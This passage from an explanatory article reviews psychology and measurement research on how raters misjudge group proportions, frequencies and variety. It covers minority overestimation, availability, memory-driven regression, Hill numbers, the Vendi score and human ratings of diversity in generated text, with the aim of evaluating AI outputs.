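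Those were estimates of national populations, which nobody can look at. People have to rely on acquaintances, news and guesswork, and as YouGov explains, they may reasonably suspect that their own experience is unrepresentative and adjust for it. The errors are also much larger than with items on a screen. In a survey described in Scientific American's *People Think Minority Groups Are Bigger Than They Really Are*, Americans put the Black share of the population at 41% on average, when it is 12%. If p0 is 50%, that corresponds to a slope of about 0.2, against 0.8 for dots. Survey errors of this size are no guide to how far raters will misjudge a set of pictures in front of them, even if part of the mechanism is the same. (Schille-Hudson and Landy, in *Scaling Uncertainty in Visual Perception and Estimation Tasks*, have taken the idea of rescaling under uncertainty to visual tasks.)

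Kardosh, Sklar and colleagues (2022) offer a rival explanation based on attention. In *Minority salience and the overestimation of individuals from minority groups*, they argue that people notice and remember too many members of a minority because uncommon things stand out. They ran 12 experiments with 942 participants in the United States and Israel. In some of them, according to Scientific American, Americans saw twenty grids of 100 faces for two seconds each and then estimated the overall share of Black faces. When the true share was 25%, white and Black participants both estimated 43% on average. When it was 45%, white participants estimated 59% and Black participants 56%. Memory could have contributed to these errors, since participants answered after the last grid, but people also overestimated the share when they answered after every grid.

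Eye movements give more direct evidence. In *Oversampling of minority categories drives misperceptions of group compositions* (Khaw, Kranton and Huettel, 2021), participants estimated the gender proportions of groups after brief glances. They looked disproportionately at the minority gender, and their errors resulted from where they had looked.

People may lean on conspicuous items in other judgments too. Ota and Maloney (2024), in *Dissecting Bayes*, measured how much each point in a scattered sample influenced people's decisions. A model in which people relied on a single extreme point fit their decisions better than one in which they properly used the whole sample.

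The reported shares alone can't settle the question. If each Black face counts w times as much as each white face in a viewer's impression, the reported odds are w times the true odds. The white participants' averages imply that w was 2.3 when 25% of the faces were Black and 1.7 when 45% were. In another of the experiments, participants reported 5% as about 15%, which implies a w of 3.3. Each face seems to count for more as its group becomes rarer, which fits the attention account. But a log-odds curve with a slope of 0.7 also fits the 25% and 45% results exactly, and it predicts a report of 17% for the 5% display, fairly close to the actual 15%.

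That curve's crossover point has to be at about 84%. If p0 is people's prior, white participants would have had to expect 84% of the faces to be Black, which is hard to believe. *The cognitive underpinnings of minority overestimation* (Kardosh and Sklar, 2026), a letter replying to Guay and colleagues, makes a similar argument without fitting a curve. The participants' estimates were above 50%, but a prior for the size of a minority lies below 50%, so moving an estimate of 45% towards that prior couldn't have produced them.

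Their other argument draws on an experiment in which either Black or white faces made up 25% of the display. Participants overestimated the Black minority more than the white one. If participants had simply moved their estimates towards the shares they expected from life in the United States, they should have overestimated the white minority more, because they would expect more white faces than Black ones.

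Gayet, Sahakian and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for social factors in the overestimation of individuals*, had already criticised that experiment for showing the faces on a white background, against which darker faces are easier to see. They repeated it with 199 people, using a white background in one version and a black background in the other, and found that the difference between Black and white minorities depended on the background. In experiments with another 195 people, they replaced the faces with dark and light grey discs and found the same pattern. Contrast with the background is therefore enough to produce the effect, even without any cue to ethnicity.

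Kardosh, Sklar and Hassin replied in 2022 with a preregistered replication, which again found that people overestimated a Black minority more than a white minority of the same size. Finding the difference again doesn't rule out contrast as its cause, and the 2026 letter relies on the difference without discussing backgrounds. Contrast might also explain some of the estimates above 50%.

Gayet and colleagues' results count against the claim that knowledge of society makes a minority stand out more. They count much less against the idea that conspicuous items get extra weight, since a dark disc on a white screen is conspicuous. They also don't support the explanation that all the error comes from adjusting an estimate towards a prior, because changing the background shouldn't change the prior.

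The carry-over experiment by Ren and colleagues adds another difficulty for that explanation. A run of small shares raised people's next estimates, but a prior learned from those displays would have lowered them. Guay and colleagues could answer that the relevant prior comes from long experience and doesn't change within an hour.

Both processes probably contribute, as Kardosh and Sklar accept. Thornton and colleagues separated two such influences in an experiment. They assigned each participant a target race and told them to choose it whenever they were unsure. This instruction should mainly affect what people report. The point of subjective equality differed by two faces out of sixteen between participants with Asian targets and those with Caucasian targets. The participant's own race shifted it by a further 1.25 faces, with both groups giving more weight to faces of the other race. This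 second shift looks like a difference in perception, and it means the make-up of a rater panel can affect its answers.

### What calibration can correct

The dispute matters because it determines how well researchers can correct raters' answers. Suppose the whole error arises when uncertain people turn an impression into a number. Researchers could then show raters golden sets, whose composition they know, estimate γ and p0 from the answers, and invert the formula to correct the answers about other sets. The correction should work for any attribute, provided that raters are about as uncertain about the golden sets as they are about the others.

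Errors of attention are harder to correct because they vary with the attribute and the display. A correction based on dark faces on a white page could be wrong for the same faces on a black page. Ueda's students gave very different answers about the same number of happy faces depending on whether the faces were in the middle or scattered. A golden set would need to match the real sets in attribute, background and layout, and ideally in who judges them. Shuffling the pictures for each rater would at least keep the raters from all giving extra weight to the same ones.

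Attention to unusual items also can't help raters notice a group that is missing altogether. *Study Finds People Often Don't Notice the Absence of Black People*, in The Journal of Blacks in Higher Education, describes a later study led by Kardosh, which found that people were much more likely to notice when a group of faces included no white people than when it included no Black people. A rater might overestimate the size of a small minority in one set of pictures and not notice that the minority is missing from the next.

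### When counting removes the problem

Counting avoids most of these errors because every item gets the same weight, regardless of where it is or how much it stands out. It takes little time for small sets of pictures. Annotators in the study by Albuquerque and colleagues spent about two seconds per image, whereas Ueda's students had about a twenty-fifth of a second per face.

People may not count even when they have time to. Participants in Tokita and Hirota's study had unlimited time, but they were told not to count and to go by a quick impression, and most showed the usual compression. Participants in Thornton and colleagues' experiments could watch for four seconds but typically answered after one to three. Researchers who want a count should therefore ask for one ("How many of these eight doctors are women?") and calculate the percentage themselves, so raters also don't have to express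 an impression as a number.

Counting works only if each item clearly has or lacks the attribute. It can't correct for a rater mistaking a woman called Robin for a man, and it is of little use for an attribute that comes in degrees, such as how formal a letter is, unless the question specifies a cutoff. Large sets are less of an obstacle, since raters can count a few screens of ten or twenty pictures and add up the totals. Texts take far longer to read, and by the twentieth story the first is no longer in view. Raters can still give an exact answer if they recorded each doctor's gender as they read, but otherwise they must rely on memory.

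## Estimating frequency from memory

Raters usually judge a set of texts from memory, because few will reread a story to check a detail. This introduces errors that don't arise when raters have pictures in view and can glance back at them.

### Remembering frequency without trying

People remember a good deal about how often things happened. Hasher and Zacks (1984), in *Automatic processing of fundamental information*, argued that people record frequency automatically, without meaning to and with little effort. If so, someone who knows that a frequency test is coming should do no better than someone who doesn't, and neither practice nor age should matter much.

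Experimenters usually tested memory for frequency with a list in which some words occur more often than others. Attig and Hasher (1980), in *The processing of frequency information by adults*, played a list of thirty words, with up to seven repetitions of each, to three groups with average ages of 22, 43 and 68. All three groups were equally sensitive to differences in frequency, and people who knew exactly what the test would be did no better than the rest. Hasher and Chromiak (1977), in *The processing of frequency information*, found that second graders picked up such differences as readily as college students, and that neither practice nor feedback helped young adults. Frequency memory also seems to be partly separate from recall. Zacks, Hasher and Sanft (1982), in *Automatic encoding of event frequency*, varied several factors they expected to affect how many words people could recall,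 and none affected how well people told frequencies apart.

*Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues, 1978) cites reviews of laboratory experiments in which average estimates were close to the true frequencies. It also cites two studies in which judged frequency rose with the logarithm of true frequency, so an increase from four occurrences to eight seemed as large as an increase from one to two.

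Later work weakened the claim without overturning it. Trying to learn frequencies still seems to help very little, but some people learn them better than others, and the ability probably declines a little with age.

A bigger difficulty for raters is that these experiments mostly tested memory for repetitions of the same word. Someone who hears "table" for the fourth time will almost certainly recognize it, but twenty biographies are all different. A reader can remember how many were about immigrants only if they noticed each time that the person was an immigrant. Lichtenstein and colleagues quote the psychologist William Estes, who wrote in 1976 that people learn frequencies accurately only if they attend to all the alternatives equally. Readers have no reason to do that for an attribute nobody has mentioned.

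### Famous names and ease of recall

Tversky and Kahneman (1973) proposed in *Availability* that people often judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, which they called the availability heuristic. This usually works because common things are easier to recall, but it misleads people when something other than frequency makes examples easy to recall.

They tested this with recorded lists of 39 names, read at one every two seconds. Each list had 19 very famous people of one sex, such as Elizabeth Taylor, and 20 less famous people of the other, such as William Fulbright. Afterwards, 99 listeners had to say whether the list contained more men or more women, and 80 of them wrongly chose the sex with the famous names. Another 86 listeners wrote down the names they could remember, on average 12.3 of the famous ones and 8.4 of the others.

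Four in five people therefore shared the same bias, but this is weak evidence of how large the bias was. The true shares were 49% and 51%, so even a slight bias could reverse the answer.

Lewandowsky and Smith (1983), in *The effect of increasing the memorability of category instances*, asked for percentages instead. One of their lists had the names of 40 famous men and of 30 women taken from the telephone directory, so 57% of the names were men's. Students estimated 64% on average, 7 points too high. But 85% of the names they could recall were men's, so an estimate based only on those names would have been 28 points too high. Either people know more about the shares than they can recall item by item, or they partly correct for uneven recall.

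When Lewandowsky and Smith showed the unknown names three times each on another list, students recalled more of them, and the average estimate for the famous sex was 56%, almost exactly right. In a further experiment, with thirty names of each sex, the unknown names had to appear five times each before people thought their sex was the more common one. Lewandowsky and Smith concluded that memorability drives the estimates. Repetition might also have affected the estimates directly, if people found it hard to count each name only once, as instructed. Leaving the unknown names on screen for longer had a similar but smaller effect, which supports their explanation. However, the correlation across people and lists between what people recalled and what they estimated was only 0.24.

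Ease of recall also affects judgments about things people have encountered over a lifetime. Tversky and Kahneman chose five consonants, including K, that are more common as the third letter of English words than as the first. Of 152 people, 105 thought most of the five were more common as the first letter, presumably because words are easier to recall by their first letter. FORRT's *Availability*, an entry in an online record of replications, lists a successful 2016 repeat of the study with about 2,900 participants.

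### Causes of death

The best-known evidence from outside the laboratory comes from Lichtenstein and colleagues, who asked students how many Americans died each year from each of 41 causes. They told one group, as a guide, that car accidents killed 50,000. That group's typical estimate was 379 for botulism, which killed about two people a year, and 25,900 for heart disease, which killed 738,000. Overestimating small numbers and underestimating large ones, as people also do with items in view, is what psychologists call regression. A second group, told instead that electrocution killed 1,000, gave lower estimates for 34 of the 41 causes, so an example number on a rating form might well shift raters' answers too.

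Lichtenstein and colleagues also thought that people overestimated dramatic causes of death, such as tornadoes and homicide, and underestimated less dramatic ones, such as asthma. When 111 students chose the more common of two causes, only 20% chose strokes over all accidents combined, although strokes killed 85% more people. The suggested explanation was availability, since newspapers report accidents and murders much more than strokes.

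Textbooks have repeated this for decades, but the part about dramatic causes has not held up well. Pachur (2024), in *The perception of dramatic risks*, reanalyzed the original data together with similar studies from Germany and Switzerland. Media coverage exaggerated dramatic causes in all three countries, but people's estimates did so only in the American data. The combined results were about seven times as likely if drama made no difference to the estimates as if it did. What did predict people's estimates was how many deaths from each cause they could recall among people they knew. Pachur suggests that people consider where their examples come from and discount those from the news. (The analysis used the rank order of the causes, so it doesn't cast doubt on regression.)

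Raters can't protect themselves in this way. They have no reason to trust the vivid biographies in a set less than the dull ones, because the same model wrote both. The experiments with lists of names are therefore a better guide for raters than the mortality studies. Vividness, like fame, can matter in small groups. In a guide to a social psychology textbook, the publisher Zanichelli (2016) cites a 1978 experiment by Rothbart and colleagues in which distinctive members had a disproportionate effect on people's impression of a group.

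### How random memory errors cause regression

It's tempting to look for a motive when a rater overestimates a small group, but random errors of memory are enough. Suppose a share p of the biographies are about immigrants, and a rater misremembers each person's status with probability e, whether or not the person is an immigrant. The share of people the rater remembers as immigrants will on average be

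p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = p + e(1 − 2p)

If 15% of the biographies are of immigrants and e is 10%, the rater will remember 22%, because there are far more non-immigrants to misremember as immigrants than the reverse. By the same formula, a true 85% becomes 78%, and only 50% stays the same. With five kinds of biography instead of two, and mistakes equally likely to land on any kind, the errors would pull every share towards a fifth, so the set would seem more evenly mixed than it was.

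This is much the same distortion that the log-odds model describes for items in view. It also makes rater noise harder to distinguish from shared bias. Memory lapses are random and differ from rater to rater, but the average estimate of a thousand such raters would still be 22%.

In *Self‐truncated sampling produces more moderate covariation judgment and related decision*, Zhang and Dai (2023) used sets of about the size raters see. They had 27 students look at cases one at a time, for example which brand a person bought and which sport they preferred, and stop when they had seen enough, typically after about twenty. Another 27 students saw the same counts in a table. The students who saw the cases one by one judged the two features less strongly related, apparently because they remembered the counts as more equal than they were. Sampling error can't explain the difference, since both groups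 had the same data.

Availability could also cause regression. Lichtenstein and colleagues mention a 1966 finding that when people recall at least one word from a category, they recall about as many from a small category as from a large one. Anyone who judged frequency by the number of examples recalled would therefore judge the categories to be closer in size than they are.

The two errors can also occur together. In *The effect of shared distinctiveness on source memory* (2020), participants saw positive and negative words from two sources, one of which supplied 67% of the words. They estimated that source's share at 61%. They also overestimated the relative frequency of negative words from the rarer source. Participants' memory for the words did not predict the size of their errors, which is another sign that recall is only part of the explanation.

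### Knowing the question in advance

There is only weak evidence that raters do better when they know the question before they start reading. Lewandowsky and Smith showed their list of 40 famous men and 30 unknown women to another class. They told 19 of the students beforehand that they would have to estimate the share of each sex, and told the other 26 only to study the list. The informed students put the share of men at 63% and the others put it at 66%, when the true share was 57%.

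Lewandowsky and Smith concluded that knowing the task made no difference. But with only 45 students, the 3-point gap has a margin of error of about 7 points either way, so the instruction's true effect could range from removing the bias to making it slightly worse. Each name also appeared for only two seconds, which left little time to count, and students would notice that a name was a man's without being warned. Raters probably have more to gain from knowing the task, because they read at their own pace and might otherwise overlook the attribute.

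Advance warning didn't help people judge how often things occurred together, either. Tversky and Kahneman describe an experiment in which the psychologist Loren Chapman told people they would have to report how often each pair of words appeared, then showed them the pairs equally often. People still thought they had seen "lion" with "tiger" more often than "lion" with "eggs". In later experiments with made-up psychiatric patients, people saw the links they expected between symptoms and drawings, even when the true relationship was the opposite. A rater who has to say how often the nurses in a set were women and the engineers were men may likewise remember too many of the expected pairings and fail to notice when a model reversed the stereotype.

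In the mortality studies, Lichtenstein and colleagues warned 30 students about the bias, explaining how publicity and vividness could mislead them, and asked them to allow for it. These students were no more accurate than students who had no explanation. But someone who has no idea how many people die of asthma can't correct an estimate just by knowing that it is probably biased. A warning might do more for a rater who has read the whole set, though none of these studies tested that.

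### The order of the texts

The order in which people see items seems to have little effect on their later estimates. In *Are All Data Created Equal?* (2014), the order of a series of values had no effect on three kinds of judgment people made about them from memory, though participants may have relied on default answers instead of the data. *Effects of Initial Experiences on Risky Choice* (2026) reports that people in a gambling task judged extreme payoffs to be slightly less frequent when they came early than when they came late, but the statistical support for this difference was weak.

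The effect of spacing is better established. Tversky and Kahneman cite experiments in which words seemed more frequent when their repetitions were far apart in a list than when close together. If this also applies to different texts that share an attribute, three biographies of immigrants would seem like more when scattered through a set than when grouped together. Shuffling the texts for each rater would help, as it does with pictures.

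### Twenty biographies

Suppose a model writes twenty biographies. Seventeen describe ordinary careers, and the other three involve a shipwreck, a kidnapping and a stolen painting. The subjects of those three are the only immigrants in the set, so the true share of immigrants is 15%. The table gives the likely effect of each source of error on a rater's estimate of this share.

| Source of error | Question comes after reading | Question comes before reading | Rater tallies while reading |
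|---|---|---|---|
| The three are easier to recall | Too high | Probably still too high | No effect |
| Random errors of memory | Too high | Too high, perhaps by less | No effect |
| The rater doesn't notice that someone is an immigrant | Too low | Mostly avoided | Mostly avoided |
| The three are scattered or come last | Slightly too high, if anything | Much the same | No effect |

A hypothetical case gives a rough idea of the first effect. If the rater can recall the three dramatic biographies and six of the others, immigrants make up 33% of the people recalled. In Lewandowsky and Smith's experiment, estimates moved about a quarter of the way from the true share to the share among recalled names. The same movement here would give an answer of about 20%.

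Random errors would also push the estimate up, because 15% is below half. They may add less than the 7 points calculated earlier, since a rater is unlikely to forget the kidnapping. But the rater may remember the kidnapping and not know whether the victim was an immigrant. This is most likely when the question is unexpected and the text mentioned the fact only in passing. Such a rater might count one immigrant, or none.

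Raters who know the question first should mostly avoid that mistake, but they could overestimate instead. A rater looking out for immigrants will connect the attribute with the three most memorable people in the set. If overlooking some immigrants would have offset the overestimate caused by easy recall, a rater who knows the question first could end up further from the truth than one who doesn't.

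If the seventeen ordinary people had been the immigrants, the true share would be 85%, and both easier recall of the other three and random errors would make the estimate too low. When the attribute is rare and belongs to forgettable biographies, random errors raise the estimate and poor recall lowers it, so the estimate could be about right by chance.

A rater who tallies immigrants while reading doesn't need to remember any of this. The rater can still misclassify people, and these mistakes follow the same formula as mistakes of memory. If three of twenty biographies are about immigrants, and the rater misclassifies 5% of immigrants and 5% of non-immigrants, the tally will average 18.5% instead of 15%. Sampling error also remains, since three in twenty is compatible with a rate of anywhere from about 3% to 38% across everything the model would write.

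Raters can also tally only attributes that someone has named beforehand. A rater who was counting immigrants may not notice that eleven of the twenty people had the same childhood, and would have to reread the set to count them.

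## What makes a set look varied

A rater who finds that eleven of the twenty people had the same childhood still has to decide how varied the set is. That depends on how many kinds of people it contains, how evenly the people are spread across those kinds, and how different the kinds are from one another. Ecologists face the same problem when they compare the wildlife of two forests, and AI researchers have borrowed their formulas.

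### Number and evenness

Suppose two models each draw eight pictures of a pet. The first draws four dogs and four parrots. The second draws five dogs, a parrot, a cat and a goldfish, so its set has twice as many kinds of animal but is mostly dogs.

A common way to combine number and evenness is the effective number of kinds:

exp(−Σ p ln p)

Here p is each kind's share of the set, and the sum is over all kinds. The exponent is the entropy, which is higher when it is harder to guess the kind of an item picked at random. The formula gives k for a set with k equally common kinds, so it gives 1 if every item is of the same kind.

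In the 4–4 set, each kind contributes −0.5 × ln 0.5 = 0.347. The total is 0.693, and e^0.693 is 2. In the 5–1–1–1 set, the dogs contribute 0.294 and each of the other three kinds contributes 0.260. The total is 1.074, and e^1.074 is 2.93. By this measure, the second set is about as varied as one with three equally common kinds, because its extra kinds raise the result by more than the surplus of dogs lowers it.

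The effective number belongs to a family called Hill numbers, which have the formula (Σ p^q)^(1/(1−q)) and give rare kinds less weight as the order q rises. At order 0, the formula counts the kinds. As q approaches 1, it becomes the entropy formula above. At order 2, it is one divided by the chance that two random picks from the set, with the first put back before the second, are the same kind. At very high orders, only the share of the most common kind matters.

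| Set | Number of kinds (order 0) | Order 1 | Order 2 | Infinite order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 pictures, 4–4 | 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 8 pictures, 5–1–1–1 | 4 | 2.9 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| 20 stories, four plots with five each | 4 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 20 stories, one plot with eleven and nine with one each | 10 | 5.3 | 3.1 | 1.8 |

The two sets of pets tie at order 3, and the even set is more varied only above that order. The ranking of the two sets of stories from the first section reverses at a lower order. The set with ten plots is more varied than the other at order 1 but less varied at order 2. There is no mathematical reason to treat any one order as correct.

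### Distance between kinds

All these formulas treat a terrier and a spaniel as no more alike than a terrier and a goldfish. The Vendi score, which Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, proposed for machine learning, takes similarity into account. The user first chooses a function that gives each pair of outputs a similarity, typically between 0 for nothing in common and 1 for identical. The similarities of n outputs form a table with n rows and n columns. Dividing every entry by n and calculating the table's eigenvalues gives n numbers, which describe how much of the set lies along each of n independent directions. They are never negative, provided the similarity function meets a technical condition, and they add up to 1. The entropy formula can therefore treat them as if they were shares:

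Vendi score = exp(−Σ λ ln λ)

where the λs are the eigenvalues. With two outputs of similarity s, the eigenvalues are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2. Two completely different outputs score 2 and two identical ones score 1. If their similarity is 0.5, the eigenvalues are 0.75 and 0.25, and the score is 1.75.

Accounting for similarity can change which of two sets scores as more varied. If the 5–1–1–1 set contains four breeds of terrier and the user sets the similarity between breeds at 0.8, its score falls from 2.9 to 1.6. The set of four dogs and four parrots still scores 2.0 if dogs and parrots count as completely different, so it now scores higher.

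The score also depends on whether particular features tend to occur together. In one of Friedman and Dieng's toy examples, two items have a similarity of 1 if they share both shape and colour, 0.5 if they share one, and 0 if they share neither. Two red circles and two blue squares score 2.0. A red circle, a red square, a blue circle and a blue square score 2.8, although both sets have two colours and two shapes in equal numbers. The average difference between pairs, a simpler and widely used measure, is the same for both sets.

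*Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026), a taxonomy of such measures, notes that the highest possible Vendi score is the number of outputs, so the sets should be the same size here too. Users of the score also face the same choices as raters. They have to decide what counts as similar, and they can decide how much rare kinds count, because *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends the score to the other Hill orders.

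### Overestimating small differences

People may misjudge how far apart items are even when they know which feature to look at. Warden, Witt and colleagues (2025), in *Overestimation of variability in ensembles of color value and size*, ran six experiments with about ninety students. On each trial, students saw nine circles, one after another, for 0.3 seconds each. The circles differed in colour value (lighter and darker shades of red, green or blue) in three experiments and in size in the other three. In each set, the values were evenly spaced, with a step of 2 to 16 pixels of diameter for size, or 2 to 16 units on the 0–255 scale that computers use for colour.

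Students reported the variability in three ways. Some picked the better match from two rows of five circles, one with steps of 6 and the other with steps of 18. Some chose between two descriptions, such as "consistent in color" and "variable in color". Others adjusted a row of five circles until it seemed to vary as much as the nine had.

In their adjustments, students overestimated steps of 2 by 160% for shades of green and 95% for size, but underestimated steps of 16 by only 4% and 11%. When they chose between rows or between descriptions, they overestimated the variability of shades by 9% to 57%, and most for green. The results for size were less consistent. Students overestimated variability among the smallest circles by 27% when choosing between rows and 41% when choosing between descriptions, but showed no reliable bias for the largest circles.

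The same bias appears with lines and dots as well as circles. Witt (2019), in *The Perceptual Experience of Variability in Line Orientation Is Greatly Exaggerated*, found that people overestimated the variation in the angles of nine lines by about 50%. Those lines also appeared one at a time, so poor memory could explain the bias. But when Witt, Fu and Dodd (2022), in *Variability of dot spread is overestimated*, showed people whole clusters of dots with no time limit, people still overestimated the spread of 20 dots by 20%, though they showed no bias with 50 dots.

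Warden and colleagues suggest that people exaggerate small differences because they set a boundary between "the same" and "different", and anything just past the boundary seems further from it than it is. They propose testing this by adding irrelevant differences, such as varying the lengths of the lines in a test about angles. The lines would then be plainly different, so the bias should shrink.

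### How far to trust these results

The experiments leave considerable doubt about the size of the bias. Warden and colleagues excluded 11 of the 37 participants in their first experiment and 7 of the 20 in their second, mostly as statistical outliers. They excluded no more than four in any other experiment. The results for shades may also have been distorted, because computer colour values don't correspond evenly to the light a screen gives off.

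The range of possible answers could also have caused some of the overestimation. Students adjusting the circles could set the step anywhere from 1 to 31 for shades and from 0 to 24 for size, so when the true step was 2, they had much more room to go too high than too low. Unsure students may also have moved their answers towards a middling value, as people may do with shares. In the size experiment, the line fitted to students' answers matches the true step at about 9. That was the average of the true steps, so the result is what we would expect if students moved their answers towards the average. For shades, the line matches the true step only at about 15, so students overestimated across nearly the whole range. Moving answers towards the average step can't explain that, but moving them towards 16, the middle of the available answers, could.

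Students also compared a row of nine circles with a row of five. With the same step, nine circles spread over a wider range than five. In the first experiment, students were equally likely to choose either row when the steps among the nine circles averaged about 6.7. Warden and colleagues counted this as overestimation because 6.7 was below both 12, halfway between the two rows, and 9, the average true step. But nine circles in steps of 6.7 have the same standard deviation as five circles in steps of 12.2, so students who matched the overall spread almost perfectly would have given the same answers.

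This objection doesn't apply to the experiments with descriptions, in which students overestimated the variability of shades by similar amounts. But those results depend on where people draw the line between "consistent" and "variable", and they need not draw it at the average of the sets they see. People may well exaggerate small differences, since several methods suggest this, but no single percentage from these studies is a good estimate of how much.

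If the bias extends to generated pictures, raters will see a set of eight nearly identical ones as more varied than it is, and will underestimate the difference in variety between a repetitive model and a varied one. They could still correctly choose the more varied of two sets, because the students' estimates rose with the true variability.

Researchers have found the bias for simple visual features but have not shown it for text, where raters might make the opposite error. Participants in experiments by Kareev and colleagues remembered a group of coloured cylinders as more uniform than it was. Witt distinguishes perception from reasoning and notes that people tend to underestimate variability when they reason about it. Comparing the plots of stories read over most of an hour is probably more like remembering and reasoning than like seeing nine circles in three seconds.

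### Layout and organization

Rearranging the same items can change how varied a set looks. Witt, Fu and Dodd cite a 1967 finding that items seem less variable when sorted, for example from smallest to largest, than when in random order. Most of the evidence on arrangement comes from marketing research, because shops want their shelves to look varied without stocking more products.

Hoch, Bradlow and Wansink (1999), in *The Variety of an Assortment*, varied the features and positions of the items in a display. Assortments seemed more varied when pairs of items differed in more features, although each additional difference added less than the one before. Differences between neighbouring items mattered more than differences between items further apart. Organized displays looked more varied to people who examined the items analytically, while random displays looked more varied to people who took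 in the whole at once. The same layout may therefore have opposite effects on a rater who checks pictures one by one and a rater who glances at the page.

In Kahn and Wansink's *The Influence of Assortment Structure on Perceived Variety and Consumption Quantities* (2004), 110 adults rated the variety of trays of jellybeans that came in 6 or 24 colours and were either sorted by colour or mixed up. The table gives the average ratings on a scale from 1 to 9.

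| Arrangement | 6 colours | 24 colours |
|---|---|---|
| Sorted by colour | 4.9 | 7.0 |
| Mixed up | 6.5 | 7.5 |

Mixing up the colours in a six-colour tray raised its rating by 1.6 points, about three quarters as much as quadrupling the number of colours in a sorted tray. But participants' estimates of the number of colours averaged about nine, and neither the arrangement nor the true number reliably changed them. Their impression of variety evidently didn't depend only on how many colours they thought there were. However, the ratings averaged four questions, one of which was whether the tray had at least one flavour the person liked, so they didn't measure variety alone.

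Both of these papers list Wansink as an author, which is a reason for caution. In 2018 Cornell University found that Wansink had committed academic misconduct, including misreporting data and using problematic statistical techniques, according to KBZK's *Celebrated food researcher to step down after research is questioned* (2018). Wansink admitted mistakes but denied fraud in a statement that Retraction Watch published in *Wansink admits mistakes, but says there was "no fraud, no intentional misreporting"* (2018). Results from other researchers deserve more weight, though Cornell's finding doesn't show that these two papers are wrong.

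Some of those results also show that arrangement matters. *Perceptions of Assortment Variety* (Morales, Kahn and colleagues, 2005) found in laboratory studies that shoppers saw more variety in a familiar type of product when the store's layout matched their own mental categories. In Victor Mejía's 2025 meta-analysis of dozens of experiments, which the Academy of Marketing Science summarizes in *What Drives Perceived Variety*, grouping similar items tended to make small assortments seem less varied because it drew attention to what the items had in common. But grouping could help people see the variety in large assortments. Most output sets for raters are small, so sorting the pictures by type would probably make a set look less varied than shuffling them would.

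### Which features count

An experiment with an invented product may be the most useful of these studies for understanding what people mean by variety. Van Herpen and Pieters (2000), in *Assortment Variety*, asked 62 students to rate the variety of twelve assortments of "jinkos". Each jinko had one of four colours, one of four shapes and one of four names. Each assortment contained 8 or 16 jinkos, grouped by colour and then by shape, and stayed on screen while the students rated it.

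Van Herpen and Pieters compared two explanations of the ratings. In the first, based on the work of Hoch and colleagues, variety is the sum of the differences between all pairs of items. In the second, variety depends on how evenly each feature's values occur (measured by entropy) and whether features go together, as when every red item is also a circle. The pairwise explanation accounted for 43% of the variation in the ratings. The feature-based explanation did better, and adding the pairwise differences did not significantly improve it. Students saw more variety when each feature's values were evenly spread and when knowing one feature didn't help to predict another.

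The number of items alone explained only 3.4% of the variation, so students didn't simply treat more items as more variety. But they saw every item at once and had no prior knowledge of jinkos. Raters who read long texts may pay more attention to the length of the set, or to whichever feature they notice first.

The finding about linked features matches how the Vendi score behaves in the circles-and-squares example. It also suggests how a model's outputs could seem monotonous even if every feature is well balanced. Suppose half the doctors in a set of pictures are women, and half the doctors work in hospitals and half in private clinics. If all the women work in hospitals and all the men in private clinics, the set has only two kinds of doctor instead of the four possible.

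Features matter just as much when a computer measures variety. Researchers who study recommendation systems often use intra-list similarity, the average similarity of all pairs of items in a list, and they have to decide what makes two items similar, such as sharing a genre. Jesse, Bauer and Jannach (2022), in *Intra-List Similarity and Human Diversity Perceptions of Recommendations*, compared different versions of the measure with over 500 people's judgments of lists of films and recipes. The measure could be a good substitute for human judgment, depending on how the researchers calculated similarity. Jesse and colleagues therefore recommend checking each version against people's judgments for its intended use.

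A list of ten thrillers from ten countries is uniform by genre and as varied as possible by country, so a question about its variety is ambiguous unless it names a feature. In a pilot test by Albuquerque and colleagues, raters did no better than chance when the question didn't name one.

### When careful raters disagree

Raters who know which feature to judge can still disagree about what makes a set varied. Suppose two raters compare the plots in the two sets of twenty stories from the first table, and both classify every story correctly. One chooses the set with ten plots because it shows a wider range of what the model can write. The other imagines a user who asks for two stories and wants different plots. This rater chooses the set with four plots, because two stories picked from it at random share a plot 21% of the time, compared with 29% for the set with ten.

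A third rater might notice that all ten plots in the larger set are about a detective solving a murder, while the four in the smaller set are a romance, a war story, a comedy and a ghost story. That rater would also choose the four-plot set, but because its plots differ more from one another. The three raters are using different definitions of variety, and none of them is mistaken.

Agreement statistics can't distinguish raters who define variety differently from raters who are careless. When definitions differ, adding raters only shows more precisely which definition is most popular.

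## Tests of raters on generated text and images

To measure how accurately raters judge variety, researchers need output sets whose variety they already know. Tevet and Berant (2020), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, produced such sets for text. They knew of no earlier thorough study of whether people can judge variety reliably.

### Sets written to be varied or repetitive

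Tevet and Berant paid crowd workers to write an ending for a story from its first four sentences, reply to a Reddit comment, or complete a line of film dialogue from its first three words. For each prompt, a worker wrote five responses that differed as much as possible in content and structure. The worker then chose one of the five and rephrased it five times, keeping its meaning. This produced one set with varied content and one with repetitive content, both in varied wording.

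One prompt was "So what did I miss in the first 20 minutes?" The varied set of replies included "Pretty much everything" and "Nothing, really", while all five replies in the repetitive set meant that not much had happened.

Ten other workers rated the variety of each set from 1 to 5. The table shows how strongly their ratings and two automatic measures correlated with the variety the writer had aimed for. The embedding measure compares the meanings of each pair of responses and was the best automatic measure on all three tasks. The word-sequence measure is the number of different word sequences in a set divided by the total number.

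| Task | Human ratings | Embedding measure | Word-sequence measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story endings | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| Replies to comments | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.34 |
| Film dialogue | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.33 |

The human ratings are better than they appear from these numbers, because when half of the sets are varied and half are repetitive, a rank correlation can reach only about 0.87, even if the ratings separate the two groups perfectly. The ratings of story endings were therefore close to perfect. With the best possible cutoff, human ratings put 95% of the story sets, 81% of the reply sets and 89% of the dialogue sets in the right group.

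People and the embedding measure both did worst on replies, which suggests that those sets were less clear-cut. Each set was labeled only by the instruction its writer received, so a set labeled "varied" may not have been varied if the worker ran out of ideas.

The less varied sets repeated words somewhat more, so raters could have scored well just by noticing the repetition. To check this, Tevet and Berant selected sets from a larger collection so that the word-sequence measure no longer distinguished the less varied sets from the more varied ones. Ratings of these sets still correlated with the intended variety at 0.78, 0.70 and 0.84, so the raters must have been judging meaning.

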